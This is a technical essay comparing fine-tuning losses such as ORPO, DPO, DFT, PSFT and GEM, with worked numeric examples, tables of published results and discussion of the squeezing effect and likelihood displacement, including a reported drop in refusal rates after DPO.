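### ORPO's odds ratio

Hong and colleagues cite the success of unlikelihood training but wanted a method that didn't need a list of tokens for each prompt. ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, compares the two responses in a preference pair instead. It first computes a per-token likelihood $P$ for each response, which is the exponential of the average log-probability of its tokens. The odds are then $P/(1-P)$, and the loss is

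$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) + \lambda L_{\text{OR}}, \qquad L_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the chosen response has a per-token likelihood of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.5. Their odds are 1.5 and 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is 0.405. Applying $\sigma$ gives 0.6, and the negative logarithm of that is 0.51. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 when they trained Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, so the term would add 0.05 to the loss, compared with 0.51 per token from the ordinary cross-entropy on the chosen response.

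The gradients are similarly lopsided. In this example, cross-entropy pushes the chosen response's average log-probability up with a strength of 1. The odds-ratio term adds 0.10 to that push and pushes the rejected response down with a strength of 0.08. If the rejected response's likelihood later falls to 0.1 and the chosen one stays at 0.6, the downward push shrinks to less than 0.01. ORPO is therefore mostly SFT with a weak penalty, which gets weaker as the rejected response becomes less likely. This fits Hong and colleagues' claim that a minor penalty is enough.

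### How much ORPO improved on SFT

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on the UltraFeedback preference pairs and tested it on AlpacaEval 1.0, which uses GPT-4 to judge whether a model's answers are better than those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Phi-2 won 48.37 per cent of the time after SFT, 50.63 per cent after SFT and DPO, and 71.80 per cent after ORPO.

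This is a large improvement, but the baselines were weak. DPO gained only about 2 points over SFT, little more than the standard error of 1.8. Other developers had used SFT and DPO to build Zephyr, a version of Mistral that scores 85.76 to 90.60 per cent on the same test. The Llama-2 baselines were worse: Hong and colleagues' own SFT and DPO models produced outputs that could not be evaluated. They take this as support for ORPO, but a faulty baseline seems at least as likely an explanation, since many people have fine-tuned Llama-2 successfully.

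The ORPO paper compares its Llama-2 model with Meta's chat versions. The ORPO model, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 81.26 per cent, against 71.34 for Meta's model of the same size and 81.09 for one almost twice as large. Meta trained its models on different data, so this comparison can't show how much the penalty contributed.

Their experiments with small OPT models are more informative because all the methods started from the same models and used the same preference data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons on HH-RLHF in which ORPO's answers beat those of the other two methods.

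| Model | ORPO against SFT | ORPO against SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 84.0 | 41.7 |
| OPT-350M | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 |

ORPO beat SFT at every size, which is good evidence that rejected responses contain useful information. It did not consistently beat DPO, which won at the smallest size. The judge was a reward model trained on the same preference dataset, so it scored answers on the distinction between chosen and rejected responses, which ORPO and DPO train on and SFT doesn't. A win over SFT therefore means that the answers looked more like chosen responses than rejected ones, and is little evidence about rare harmful answers.

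### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. DPO has no cross-entropy term and trains only on the comparison between the two responses:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, which has usually been through SFT. Each fraction measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from its starting point.

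Suppose the starting model gives the reference answer about bleach a probability of 0.10 and the harmful answer 0.01. The table compares this model with two that DPO might produce with $\beta = 1$.

| Model | Reference answer | Harmful answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| First outcome | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Second outcome | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.18 |

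The second outcome has the lowest loss, even though the reference answer is half as likely as before. DPO rewards the gap between the two answers, and a model can widen that gap while lowering the probability of both. The loss doesn't determine where the other 94.9 per cent of the probability goes. It could go to polite warnings or to other harmful answers that aren't in the data.

DPO also differs from the other two methods in how strongly it lowers the rejected response's log-probability. The gradient of its loss with respect to that log-probability starts at $\beta/2$, however unlikely the response already is, and shrinks only as the gap between the two responses grows.

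### The squeezing effect

When Ren and Sutherland tracked various responses during DPO, every one of them became less likely, including the chosen response. They explain where the probability went with the squeezing effect, the shift towards already dominant tokens that appeared in the three-token bleach example. At a single token it works as follows:

1. The penalty reverses the cross-entropy step. It lowers the rejected token's logit with a strength of one minus its probability, so the push is strongest when the token is already rare.
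2. It raises every other logit in proportion to that token's probability, so the likeliest token gets the largest rise.
3. The softmax denominator grows with it. Tokens whose logits rose by less than the average, weighted by probability, become less likely.

The table shows one step of size 1 on four tokens with free logits. The rejected token is already unlikely in the first case and is the most likely token in the second.

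| Token | Rare: before | Rare: after | Common: before | Common: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected token | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Stock phrase | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Reference token | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Another good token | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Penalising the common token helps all three alternatives. Penalising the rare one helps only the stock phrase, which gains 9 percentage points. Less than one of these comes from the rejected token, and about six come from the reference. For a small step of size $\eta$ on a rejected token $c$, the change for any other token $i$ is

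$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta \left( p_i + p_c - \sum_j p_j^2 \right)$$

This is the cross-entropy formula for unmentioned tokens with its sign reversed, so penalties do the most unintended harm to confident models. SFT makes models more confident about their training data, and Ren and Sutherland confirmed an earlier finding that the longer a model is trained with SFT before DPO, the more probability both the chosen and rejected responses lose during DPO.

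DPO also pushes the chosen response up. Where the two responses share a prefix, the proportional parts of the two pushes cancel, so the chosen token's logit rises, the rejected token's falls, and the other logits don't change. Squeezing therefore starts after the responses diverge, at prefixes where only the downward push applies. It can still affect the chosen response because the same parameters compute the logits at all these prefixes.

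The *greedy response* is the one a model writes by taking its most likely token at every step. In the experiments, its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 during DPO, while the responses in the preference pairs became less likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after DPO.

Their remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so lowering their probability later resembles the second case in the table more than the first. The copy trained on both did slightly worse straight after SFT, but the judges preferred it after DPO.

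Another remedy is to sample the rejected responses from the current model, since its own responses tend to be more probable under that model than ones from a fixed dataset. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, also multiply the rejected response's term in DPO by a weight that approaches zero as the response's average log-probability falls. They tested their method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which reads images and text. On MMBench, a set of questions about images, ordinary DPO left the model at its original 84.9 per cent, SFT raised it to 86.2, and their method raised it to 89.6. Their method also changes the SFT stage before DPO, so the weight may not account for all of the gain.

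### When the preferred answer loses to its opposite

The preference loss can fall while the preferred responses also become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can be harmless if the probability goes to a paraphrase, but they wanted to know whether it can go to something worse.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement and a question about whether the model agreed with it, and the answer was a single token. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating this for ten different prompts. If the logits were free parameters, DPO could never lower the preferred token's probability here, because both answers follow the same prefix. The probability fell in every run, by at least 0.21.

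When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the average probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while tokens including "No" and "Never" gained. The effect was milder when the two answers were opposites, as training to prefer "Yes" over "No" mostly moved probability to other forms of "Yes", such as "Yes" with a leading space.

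This happens because of how a model computes logits. The model computes a vector from the text so far, called the *hidden embedding*, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If these two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their unembeddings share cancels out, and moving in the remaining direction may raise some other token's logit more than the preferred token's.

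An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number measures disagreement and the second measures how plain a word is. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), which means less disagreement and more plainness. Moving the hidden embedding by that amount changes the logit of "Never" by −3, that of "No" by −1 and that of "Yes" by +3. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. (Training also changes the tokens' vectors, which this example ignores.)

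Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied with the requests.

To find the pairs responsible, they derived the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. It adds up the hidden embeddings at every position in each response and combines the two sums:

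$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l \rangle - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

where $h_w$ is the sum for the preferred response and $h_l$ the sum for the rejected one. If the two sums are identical, the score is zero. If they are at right angles, it is minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. High scores mark pairs that the model represents similarly, and these are the pairs most likely to lower the preferred response's probability. On two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, the score identified the training examples that contributed most to the displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

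Removing pairs with high scores prevented the collapse in refusals. It also worked better than adding a cross-entropy term on the preferred responses, although Razin and colleagues show in theory that such a term should help. ORPO includes such a term, which gives it some protection against displacement, but these results suggest that developers shouldn't rely on it for pairs of similar responses.

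### Selecting references instead

Since penalties bring these risks, developers might do better to focus on choosing good references. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches most directly in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*. They studied small models that fill a gap in a program, as a code editor's autocomplete does. Such models often invent functions or variables that don't exist in the project.

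The researchers took about 100,000 gaps from real programs and used the developer's own code as the reference for each. Three OpenAI models wrote plausible but wrong completions as the rejected responses. The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with SFT on the references alone, or with DPO or ORPO on the references paired with the rejected responses. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model exactly reproduced the developer's code on Delulu, a test of invented code.

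| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.9 | 58.7 | 13.3 | 59.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 42.9 | 61.7 | 24.2 | 62.4 |

SFT came within about a point of ORPO without training on any rejected completions, and DPO left both models much worse than before. The failure to stop at the end of the gap, which Erfanian and colleagues blame for DPO's collapse, explains only a small part of it. When they cut each completion to the length of the developer's code, DPO's scores rose only to 16.9 and 25.8 per cent, so the code itself was usually wrong too. The squeezing effect is a plausible cause, since other models had written the rejected completions, but poorly chosen training settings could also produce a result this bad.

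They conclude that SFT is enough when developers select references for difficulty. The main experiment doesn't test that, because it didn't filter the examples by difficulty. In a separate experiment, three judge models assessed each wrong completion, and the team ranked the examples by how many judges the completion fooled. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.7 per cent after SFT on 5,000 easy examples and 37.7 per cent after SFT on 5,000 hard ones. Selection helped, but both scores were below the model's 42.9 per cent without fine-tuning.

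The task better explains the main result. A gap in a program usually has one correct completion, or very few, so cross-entropy does little harm by pushing down all the alternatives. It does more harm on the bleach question, which has many good answers, because it pushes down good alternatives along with bad ones.

Most of the references were about one line long, and the 3-billion-parameter model learned from them to write short completions everywhere. ORPO's penalty did not prevent this either. On a test that requires several lines of Python, the model's score fell from 27.1 per cent to 11.0 per cent after SFT and to 9.3 per cent after ORPO.

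### Learning from the model's own mistakes

In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of negative examples by training models on their own mistakes. They had each model answer 3,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset eight times each. Correct answers got a reward of 1 and incorrect ones got −0.2.

The obvious loss would be cross-entropy multiplied by the reward, but then a model could lower its loss for ever by making a wrong answer ever less likely. Liu and colleagues therefore use the probability itself for the wrong answers, instead of its logarithm:

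$$L_{\text{RIFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\left[r \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{incorrect}}\left[r\, \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The second term would hardly matter for whole responses, because the probability of a long response is so close to zero. It does matter for individual tokens, and the paper explains its effect at that level. The next table compares how strongly three penalties, each with a weight of 1, push down a penalised token's logit.

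| Probability of the token | Penalty on $\log p$ | RIFT's penalty on $p$ | Unlikelihood, $-\log(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

All three penalties move the logits in the same direction and differ only in strength. The penalty on the logarithm is strongest for rare tokens, where squeezing is worst, while the other two barely affect them.

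The fairest comparison for RIFT is with rejection sampling, which here means SFT on only the correct answers from the same samples. The table gives average accuracy (%) on seven mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Correct answers only | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 |

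RIFT did best with every model. Its lead over rejection sampling was largest where the model had most often given both right and wrong answers to the same problem, as one would expect if the contrast between them was useful.

However, Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000002 for RIFT and DPO but 0.00001 for SFT and rejection sampling, so part of the lead could come from the lower learning rate. Changing the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 made almost no difference. They see this as a sign of robustness, but it is also consistent with the penalty contributing little. A run with the weight set to zero and the same learning rate would show how much the penalty contributes.

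If the gain is real, RIFT probably succeeded where DPO on code failed partly because the model had just generated the wrong answers it was trained against. Most tokens in those answers were therefore likely under the model, and reducing the probability of likely tokens is safer than reducing that of unlikely ones.

### One wrong answer and many right ones

Negated questions reverse the situation in the code study. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has one obvious wrong answer, Madrid, and many right ones. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that current models often answer "Madrid" anyway. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to avoid this error, using several methods including their own, ALiT, and tested the model on new questions of the same kind.

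The first column of results shows how often the model changed its answer when the question contained a negation. The second shows what share of the changed answers were still of the right type, such as a city. The third measures variety as the share of answers other than the most common one for that type of question. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Answer changed | Right type | Variety |
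|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 100 | 91 |
| SFT | 97 | 100 | 8 |
| Unlikelihood | 100 | 54 | 75 |
| DPO | 100 | 43 | 74 |
| ALiT | 97 | 100 | 87 |

The two penalties removed the old answer most reliably and kept far more variety than SFT, but about half of the new answers were of the wrong type. The share of questions with a changed answer of the right type (the product of the first two columns) was 54 per cent for unlikelihood training and 43 per cent for DPO, both below the untrained model's 58 per cent. On five other sets of questions, both penalties reached about 52 per cent on this measure, slightly above the untrained model's 45 per cent, but SFT reached 86 per cent.

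SFT failed in a different way, by teaching the model one stock answer for each type of question. These stock answers made up about 92 per cent of its answers. A model that always says "Paris" is right when asked for the capital of France but wrong when asked what is not the capital. When the original answer was also the model's usual answer to negated questions, SFT lowered the rate of changed answers from 34.2 to 18.8 per cent.

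ALiT avoids both problems better because it specifies which tokens should gain probability. Yoon and colleagues measure how the word "not" already shifts the model's logits, increase that shift until another token becomes more probable than the old answer, and train the model to match the resulting probabilities across the whole vocabulary. The old answer loses probability, and the model's existing knowledge determines which cities gain it. In the hard cases where the old answer was also the usual one, ALiT raised the rate of changed answers only from 34.2 to 40.2 per cent.

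## Training on reference responses with a different loss

Researchers test whether cross-entropy itself is at fault by training copies of a model on the same references with different losses and no rejected responses. Several new losses have beaten cross-entropy in these tests, some by a wide margin. None of them uses information about which alternatives are bad, so their gains must come from something else.

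### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each reference token's cross-entropy loss by the probability the model assigns to that token. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, once with cross-entropy and once with DFT. They tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks, sampling 16 answers to each question. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

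| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

DFT beat SFT at all four learning rates tested on the smaller Qwen model, so a badly chosen learning rate for SFT doesn't explain the gap. A different group, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), replicated the result in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used the same dataset and benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 19.15 per cent after SFT and 26.04 per cent after DFT.

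Better references helped nearly as much as the new loss. When Wu and colleagues switched to solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, with the incorrect ones removed, the smaller Qwen model scored 29.16 per cent after SFT and 38.19 after DFT. Plain SFT gained 11 points with the new data, compared with the 14 points DFT had gained on the original data. Some of the 11 points may come from a change in the number of epochs.

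With DFT, a model misses most of what it could learn from references to which it assigns low probability. For a vocabulary of two tokens with freely adjustable logits and a step size of 1, raising a reference token's probability from 0.001 to above 0.5 takes four steps with cross-entropy and about 500 with DFT.

This is a serious drawback when the references contain new information. On the factual questions in Natural Questions, Wu and colleagues' model scored 31.24 per cent before training, 36.62 after SFT and 30.14 after DFT. Results on programming depend on the starting model. DFT raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score across eight programming languages from 57.76 to 62.30 per cent, while SFT left it at 57.62. That model already specialised in code. When Zhu, Su and colleagues trained the older and more general LLaMA-2-7B on code, SFT raised its average from 20.3 to 26.4 per cent and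 DFT lowered it to 19.8.

### Why DFT raises scores in mathematics

Wu and colleagues' derivation of DFT from reinforcement learning applies to whole responses, but a version of DFT that weights whole responses left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 15.75 per cent, slightly below its score before training. Only the version that weights each token separately produced the large gain, so the derivation can't fully explain that gain.

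A simpler possibility is that DFT makes models more confident. Suppose that, across many similar prompts, 60 per cent of the references start with "No" and 40 per cent with "Don't". Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these percentages. DFT maximises the average probability of the reference token, which is 0.52 for a model that matches the percentages and 0.60 for one that always writes "No". Given enough training, DFT therefore leads the model to always make the most common choice.

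Extra confidence helps on these benchmarks because Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so the software drew each token with the probability the model gave it. A solution may run to hundreds of tokens, and any draw can pick an unlikely token that spoils the argument. A more confident model picks such tokens less often, even if it has learned no more mathematics.

Their measurements fit this account. After DFT, more of the training tokens had either very high or very low probabilities. The least likely ones were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", where a writer often has several equally good options. DFT also helped when the references were the model's own correct answers. Trained on these, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 35.43 per cent with DFT and 23.97 per cent with cross-entropy. Few tokens in those answers can have had a very low probability under the model, so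 protection from unfamiliar references is unlikely to explain the gain.

In their September 2026 study of token reweighting, Li, He and colleagues show mathematically that such methods can't reverse the push towards a reference token, but they don't test why the methods work. Their results do offer some indirect evidence about why reweighting works, because they compared several rules for setting the weights:

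- EAFT reduces the weight where the model confidently prefers a different token.
- ProFit ignores reference tokens to which the model gives a low probability.
- DFT uses the probability itself as the weight.

The table shows average accuracy on the same five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | SFT | EAFT | ProFit | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.47 | 14.40 | 26.92 | 32.81 |
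| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.93 | 22.73 | 34.44 | 37.52 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.00 | 19.75 | 32.67 | 34.66 |

EAFT made almost no difference, which suggests that cross-entropy doesn't do its damage mainly by overriding sensible preferences. Gains appeared only with rules that also reduce the push towards unlikely tokens when the model is uncertain. Cross-entropy keeps probability spread over many tokens at those positions, whereas DFT and ProFit let it concentrate.

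Li, He and colleagues' own method, SCALE, points the same way. It starts with ordinary SFT and then freezes the result. If $W$ is a block of the original model's weights, $\Delta W$ the change that SFT made to it and $h$ the block's input, SCALE computes

$$Wh + \lambda\, \Delta W h$$

SCALE learns when to raise or lower $\lambda$ by making the model's next-token predictions as confident as possible, without rewarding the reference tokens. The three models then scored 37.84, 43.60 and 36.57 per cent, higher than with DFT. These figures are too favourable, because the researchers tried 42 ranges for $\lambda$ and reported the one that scored best on the test questions. But even when $\lambda$ could only vary between 0 and 1, SCALE beat plain SFT in mathematics. A model trained with cross-entropy may therefore gain much of DFT's advantage if something makes it more confident. Comparing the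 models' greedy responses would show how much of the advantage remains without random sampling.

### Limiting how far the model moves

Zhu, Su and colleagues found that DFT can be unstable. It trains hardest on references that the model already finds fairly likely, which makes them likelier still and increases their weight. The model then concentrates on a shrinking part of the data and drifts away from its starting point. Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) adds a penalty for drifting:

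$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = L_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty, usually 0.05. The researchers tested it by training LLaMA-2-7B on medical exam questions. The table gives average accuracy on three medical tests, in per cent. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25.

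| Training | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.38 | 31.38 |
| SFT | 33.37 | 35.71 |
| SFT with the anchor | 30.95 | 31.85 |
| DFT | 29.19 | 38.06 |
| ASFT | 42.03 | 39.98 |

With 10,000 examples, the anchor and the DFT weighting each made the model slightly worse alone, but together they raised its accuracy by more than 10 points. The anchor therefore seems to correct a specific problem with DFT. It is uncertain how large that problem is, because another table in the same paper lists DFT at 25.97 per cent for what appears to be the same experiment. DFT also overtook SFT with 100,000 examples, so its instability matters most when data are scarce. In mathematics, ASFT beat DFT by 4.5 points with 100,000 examples but was half a point behind with 30,000. ASFT needs a second copy of the model during training, which raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes, though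 a version that trains only a small set of added weights used 41.

Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning (PSFT), from Zhu, Xie and colleagues, instead limits how fast probabilities change. It stops a reference token's gradient once the token's probability is 28 per cent above its value under a recent version of the model. The software refreshes that version regularly, so a token's probability can still rise from 0.001 to 0.5, but this takes about 25 refreshes. The next table shows results, in per cent, for two models trained on long mathematical solutions. The last column is for models that had ordinary SFT before PSFT. The "other subjects" average covers seven tests, including IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

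| Model and test | Before | SFT | PSFT | SFT, then PSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 37.98 | 47.99 | 46.98 | 48.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other subjects | 59.85 | 57.90 | 61.26 | 58.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval alone | 73.94 | 54.42 | 73.03 | 55.07 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 20.11 | 36.80 | 35.93 | 38.36 |
| Llama3.1-8B, other subjects | 52.70 | 50.49 | 59.25 | 53.48 |
| Llama3.1-8B, IFEval alone | 78.10 | 33.45 | 69.75 | 33.08 |

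With PSFT, the models learned almost as much mathematics as with SFT and kept far more of their ability to follow instructions. For the Qwen model, about four fifths of PSFT's lead outside mathematics came from IFEval, so the benefit was narrower than the average suggests. When a short period of ordinary SFT came before PSFT, nearly all of the benefit on IFEval disappeared. This suggests that cross-entropy damages instruction following early in training, when many reference tokens are still unlikely and their probabilities can rise quickly. The tokens that PSFT held back most often were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are typical of reasoning models' writing.

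PSFT also helped later training with preference pairs. Zhu, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the chosen responses from UltraFeedback, using either PSFT or SFT, and then ran DPO. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the PSFT model scored lower than the SFT model before DPO (11.4 per cent against 17.9) but higher afterwards (36.4 against 26.5). The squeezing effect may explain part of this difference, because DPO does the most unintended harm to confident models and PSFT leaves a model less confident than SFT does.

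### Variety and GEM

With one reference per prompt, each pass of cross-entropy fine-tuning lowers the probability of other, equally good answers, so the model's answers become less varied. Zhu, Xie and colleagues saw this in the *entropy* of their models' predictions, which is lower when probability is concentrated on fewer tokens. Under SFT, entropy dropped noticeably each time the model started another pass through the same references.

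GEM, by Li, Chen and colleagues, changes how hard training pushes each token. For every token $j$ with probability $p_j$, it computes a sharpened weight:

$$w_j = \frac{p_j^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/\beta}}$$

A training step raises the reference token's logit in proportion to $1 - w_r$ and lowers each other token $j$'s logit in proportion to $w_j$. With $\beta = 1$ this is cross-entropy. The researchers used $\beta = 0.7$, which gives likely tokens larger weights and unlikely tokens smaller ones. The logits of unlikely alternatives therefore fall less, and the upward push on the reference token shrinks sooner as that token becomes likely. If the reference token has a probability of 0.99 and one other token has the rest, the push is 0.01 under cross-entropy and about 0.0014 under GEM.

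Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback for three epochs with each loss. The two models did equally well when they gave one answer, but the model trained with GEM did better when each could make many attempts.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's predictions | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Chat, one answer: wins against GPT-4 | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Programming, one answer: correct | 32.7% | 32.6% |
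| Programming, 100 answers: at least one correct | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Average drop on six general tests | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

In chat, when a reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GEM's win rate was 3.1 points higher than cross-entropy's. Two common remedies for overfitting, weight decay and adding noise to the model's inputs, left entropy at 0.41 and 0.43, so they didn't reproduce the effect of changing the loss. GEM and cross-entropy scored equally on single answers, so the added variety didn't reduce ordinary quality on these tests.

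However, GEM protects rare alternatives whether they are good or bad. In the four-token bleach example, one cross-entropy step lowers the probability of the harmful opening "Yes" from 0.20 to 0.163. A GEM step lowers it only to 0.170 and takes more probability from the harmless "Don't".

The three losses also treat rare mistakes in the references differently. Suppose 5 per cent of the references for some type of prompt begin with a harmful token and the rest begin with a safe one. The table shows the best possible model under each loss.

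| Loss | Safe opening | Harmful opening |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95% | 5% |
| DFT | 100% | 0% |
| GEM with $\beta = 0.7$ | 89% | 11% |

The GEM figures follow from a proof by Li, Chen and colleagues that GEM's ideal model gives each token a share proportional to $p^\beta$, where $p$ is the token's share in the source. This flattens the distribution. DFT looks safest here only because the harmful opening is in the minority. If 5 per cent of the references were careful and 95 per cent careless, a model trained with DFT would stop producing careful responses, while one trained with GEM would produce them more than 5 per cent of the time.

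DFT concentrates probability and improves the average single attempt at a mathematics problem, whereas GEM spreads probability and improves the best of many attempts.

### The direction of KL divergence

Since cross-entropy minimises forward KL, another natural change is to minimise reverse KL. Researchers compare the two directions mostly in distillation, where a teacher model supplies the probabilities that reverse KL requires.

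Results comparing forward and reverse KL seem to conflict. In *self-distillation*, a model learns to match a copy of itself, usually one with extra information in its prompt. An October 2026 study of self-distillation found that forward KL taught new facts better than reverse KL (38.00 against 11.00 per cent). In *agent distillation*, a model learns from a teacher how to carry out tasks. A study of agent distillation from the same month found that reverse KL preserved earlier abilities better.

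Both findings can hold, because learning a new fact requires a large change to the probability of an unlikely token, while preserving an ability requires leaving most of the model's predictions unchanged. Suppose a model must learn someone's year of birth. It gives the right year a probability of 0.001 and a wrong year 0.90, while the teacher gives the right year 0.90. The table shows how strongly a training step pushes each logit, treating all the other years as one token.

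| Token | Teacher | Model | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right year | 0.90 | 0.001 | +0.90 | +0.01 |
| Wrong guess | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.85 | −0.21 |
| Other years | 0.05 | 0.099 | −0.05 | +0.20 |

Forward KL pushes up the probability of the right year about 95 times as hard as reverse KL. Reverse KL multiplies each push by the model's own probability for the token, so at first it mostly moves probability from the wrong guess to other wrong years. Both losses have the same optimum here, but a model trained with reverse KL may not get near it in a training run of ordinary length.

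The same multiplication can protect old abilities. If the teacher uses a phrase or method that the model almost never uses, reverse KL barely pushes the model to adopt it, as long as the teacher also gives the model's usual approach reasonable probability. The model changes less, so its other skills are less likely to suffer. Forward KL, by contrast, pushes the model to cover everything the teacher might write.

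The effect of the KL direction also depends on the target. Forward KL helps a model learn when the target is a new teacher. In ASFT, the anchor's target is the starting model, so forward KL instead helps the model retain what it learned earlier, by penalising it for making unlikely anything the starting model would have written. Zhu, Su and colleagues compared both directions for this anchor and found that forward KL gave higher accuracy on the medical tests.

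Experiments that compare forward and reverse KL also need to keep the source of the responses fixed. Researchers often compute forward KL on the teacher's responses and reverse KL on the model's own. Training on a model's own fresh responses can reduce forgetting even with ordinary cross-entropy, so a comparison that changes both the source and the direction can't show that the direction caused the result.

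### Harmful and dishonest outputs

Most of these experiments measured accuracy in mathematics, programming or multiple-choice exams. A loss that reduces wrong answers to mathematics problems may not reduce other undesired responses, such as dangerous advice or confident lies.

The closest evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that Zhu, Xie and colleagues also ran. Their Qwen model scored 66.10 per cent before training, 63.14 after SFT and 67.16 after PSFT. Their Llama model scored 55.14, 67.08 and 68.69. Both models scored higher after PSFT than after SFT, but SFT with cross-entropy lowered Qwen's score by 3 points and raised Llama's by 12, so it doesn't consistently make models less truthful.

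DFT learns slowly from references that the model gives a low probability. This can be an advantage in mathematics but could be a disadvantage in safety training, because a pretrained model may give a refusal a very low probability after a dangerous request. A model trained with DFT on refusals might therefore go on answering such requests. PSFT should eventually learn the refusals, and GEM might learn them while leaving some probability on harmful alternatives. These are predictions from the formulas, not experimental results. Researchers could test them by training copies of one model with each loss on the same mixture of refusals and ordinary answers, sampling many responses from each, and counting the harmful answers and needless refusals.
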